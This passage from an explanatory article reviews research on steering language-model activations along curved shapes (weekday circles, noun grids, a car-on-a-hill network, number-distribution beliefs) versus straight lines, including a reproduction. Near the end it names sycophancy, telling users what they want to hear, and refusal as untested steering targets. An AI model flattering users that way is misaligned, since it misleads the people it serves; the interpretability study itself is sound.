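| Departure, learned path | 0.009 | 0.046 | 0.035 | 0.531 |
| Probability of the target at the end, straight line or spline | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| Same, learned path | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.07 | 0.79 |

When both methods replaced the same components, the curve had almost no advantage over the straight line. But neither method steered the model properly. Even at the end of the path, the intended weekday had a probability of only 5 percent, and a day of the week was the most probable token at only 4 to 5 percent of the points along the way. Two methods that barely change the output will get similar scores, so this result isn't a serious problem for the original claim, but it leaves open how much the shape contributed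 in the original experiment.

The learned path steered more strongly, but it stayed closer to the output curve only in the two tasks with few possible answers. Oozeer and colleagues acknowledge that the steering was stronger partly because the method replaces the whole activation.

### From outputs back to activations

Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the test in reverse. They chose a path along the output curve and searched for activations that would produce it. The search began with the straight line, so any curvature had to come from matching the outputs. They measured how closely the resulting activations followed the activation curve, with an $R^2$ of 1 for a perfect match. The $R^2$ was 0.75 to 0.78 for weekdays, months and letters, and 0.47 for ages, compared with 0.23 to 0.42 for the straight line.

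The search varied only 32 of the 64 components, so this test doesn't depend on replacing different amounts of the layer. It supports a connection between the curve and the output, although the match is far from exact. Some mismatch is expected, since different activations can lead to the same output. *Activation Flow* (2026) cites a related result, that different steering vectors at one layer can have the same effect on behaviour to first order.

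All three routes can count as shortest paths if the cost of movement varies from place to place. The straight line is shortest when every movement costs the same. The activation curve is shortest when movement through regions where activations rarely occur costs enough extra. On a circle, the route around the edge beats every shortcut if the interior costs more than 1.57 times as much per unit of length. The third cost depends on how far a movement shifts the output:

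$$G_F(h) = J(h)^\top g\,J(h) + \epsilon I ,$$

where $J$ contains the rates at which the output changes with each activation, $g$ measures distance between outputs, and the small constant $\epsilon$ keeps the cost of every direction above zero. The last section's colour unit, which the output ignores, would cost almost nothing to change under this rule.

### A grid of words and a car on a hill

The model could have learned the weekday curve from its training text. To test a shape that the model could not have learned in advance, the researchers assigned arbitrary nouns to the 25 points of a grid. The prompt listed the nouns visited on a random walk of 2,048 steps. This list alone was enough for the model's activations to form a curved sheet that resembled the grid. Steering along one direction of the sheet changed the predicted column but not the row, and steering along the other changed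 the row but not the column. When steering followed a straight path instead, the predictions again jumped between the endpoints.

Another experiment used a small network that predicts the next image of a car in a valley. The activations for the car's positions form a curve that folds back on itself, so distant positions can have similar activations. Distances along the activation and output curves correlated at 0.996, compared with 0.06 for straight-line distances. The researchers calculated the "output" probabilities from distances between activations, which makes this contrast weaker evidence. The predicted images are more independent evidence. Steering along the curve moved the car smoothly up the hill, whereas steering along the straight path produced blurred cars and a sudden jump.

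A linear probe could still recover the car's position from the same activations, with an $R^2$ of about 0.95. So a feature can be easy to read with a linear function but hard to change by adding one vector.

### Steering an estimate of a mean

*The Shape of Beliefs* (Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026), an earlier Goodfire study, found the same contrast in Llama 3.2 1B. The researchers gave the model long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, its predictions for the next one roughly matched that distribution. They call the model's internal estimate of the mean and spread a "belief". When they varied the mean from 300 to 700 with the standard deviation fixed at 100, the average activations followed a curve.

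They then steered the model from a mean of 300 towards 700. On the straight path, the predictions were much too spread out by the time their mean reached 500. Along the curve, the spread stayed close to 100.

A normal distribution doesn't by itself require a curved path. The logarithm of its probabilities is

$$\log p(x) = -\frac{x^2}{2\sigma^2}+\frac{\mu x}{\sigma^2}+\text{constant},$$

so with a fixed standard deviation $\sigma$, changing the mean $\mu$ moves the scores for all numbers along a straight line. Averaging the scores for means of 300 and 700 gives a mean of 500 with exactly the same spread. The steering took place in the last layer, where only a normalization and one linear map separate the activations from the scores. The wider spread must therefore come from the normalization or from differences between the model's outputs and true normal distributions.

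The wide predictions may also not be unnatural. When the numbers in a list suddenly switched from a mean of 300 to 700, the mean of the model's predictions adjusted quickly, but their spread first grew and took about 300 tokens to return to normal. The model thus passes through broad distributions when its evidence changes. The steered outputs are unusual compared with the model's predictions for lists with a constant mean, the kind the researchers used to draw the curve.

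In May 2026, an independent researcher repeated the study with the same model. The curved shapes appeared again, and steering in a straight line again widened the predictions, while steering along the curve largely preserved their spread. The researcher also confirmed that the effects of mean and spread on the activations aren't additive.

Two details held up less well in the reproduction. Sarfati and colleagues trained linear probes for particular means and reported that they could accurately estimate the probes for the means in between. The reproduction found a much weaker match, even with the original code. The original study also found that the probes needed fewer dimensions in the last layer than in the layers before it. This drop disappeared when the probes were trained with a different optimizer, so it came at least partly from the fitting method. Neither problem affects the steering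 result, but the reproduction covers only number sequences in one model, not the weekday experiments.

### What the linear view still explains

Goodfire accepts that straight steering works when a concept lies on a line. *The World Inside Neural Networks* calls linear models "surprisingly powerful" and notes that some definitions of "linear" allow curved shapes. The weekday circle lies in a plane, so two directions describe every point on it. Someone who defines a linear feature as a small subspace can accept the circle and still hold the linear representation hypothesis. The experiments conflict only with the stricter version, in which each concept has one direction and one vector changes it.

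The probes of Sarfati and colleagues support the broader version. At every layer, a linear classifier could tell the nine means apart with 87 to 99 percent accuracy. A probe trained to separate two neighbouring means did progressively worse on pairs further along the curve, so no single direction worked for the whole range.

Straight steering is also a good approximation over short distances. *PersonaManifold* (2026), which studies how language models represent personas, compares the distance between two personas along the surface with the straight-line distance. The two routes almost coincide where the surface is nearly flat. Nobody has yet shown that the concepts people most want to control lie on curves. Wurgaft and colleagues name refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) among the cases that remain to be tested.

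However, steering a model successfully with a direction doesn't establish what that direction means. *Activation Flow* points out that a vector can change a behaviour but be poor at detecting it, and can push activations to places that almost no prompt would produce.

Curves also make it harder to use dictionaries to follow features through training. Goodfire describes a curve that arranges words by how closely they rhyme with "-ore". A sparse autoencoder needed at least 23 dictionary entries to reconstruct it, with labels such as "Words beginning with 'Hor'" and one about parties in legal opinions. None of the labels is about rhyme. A later study in Goodfire's *The Neural Geometry Series* (2026) reassembles curves from such entries. If researchers tracked the entries separately across checkpoints, a single curve forming could look like many unrelated features appearing.

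### One checkpoint at a time

All these experiments steer trained networks, using features that the researchers chose beforehand and values whose order they mostly knew. For such features, the results support the causal claim that moving activations along the curve changes the output in an orderly way. It is less certain how much the curve's shape itself contributes, because the main comparison with a straight path also changed how much of the layer was replaced.

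Steering can't show whether the route taken during training matters, because two networks with identical weights respond identically to steering, however they reached those weights. Repeating the weekday experiment at successive checkpoints could show when the circle begins to affect the answers. Testing the route's effect would require networks that learn similar circles by different routes, which Krishnagopal's path-shortening optimizer might help produce.
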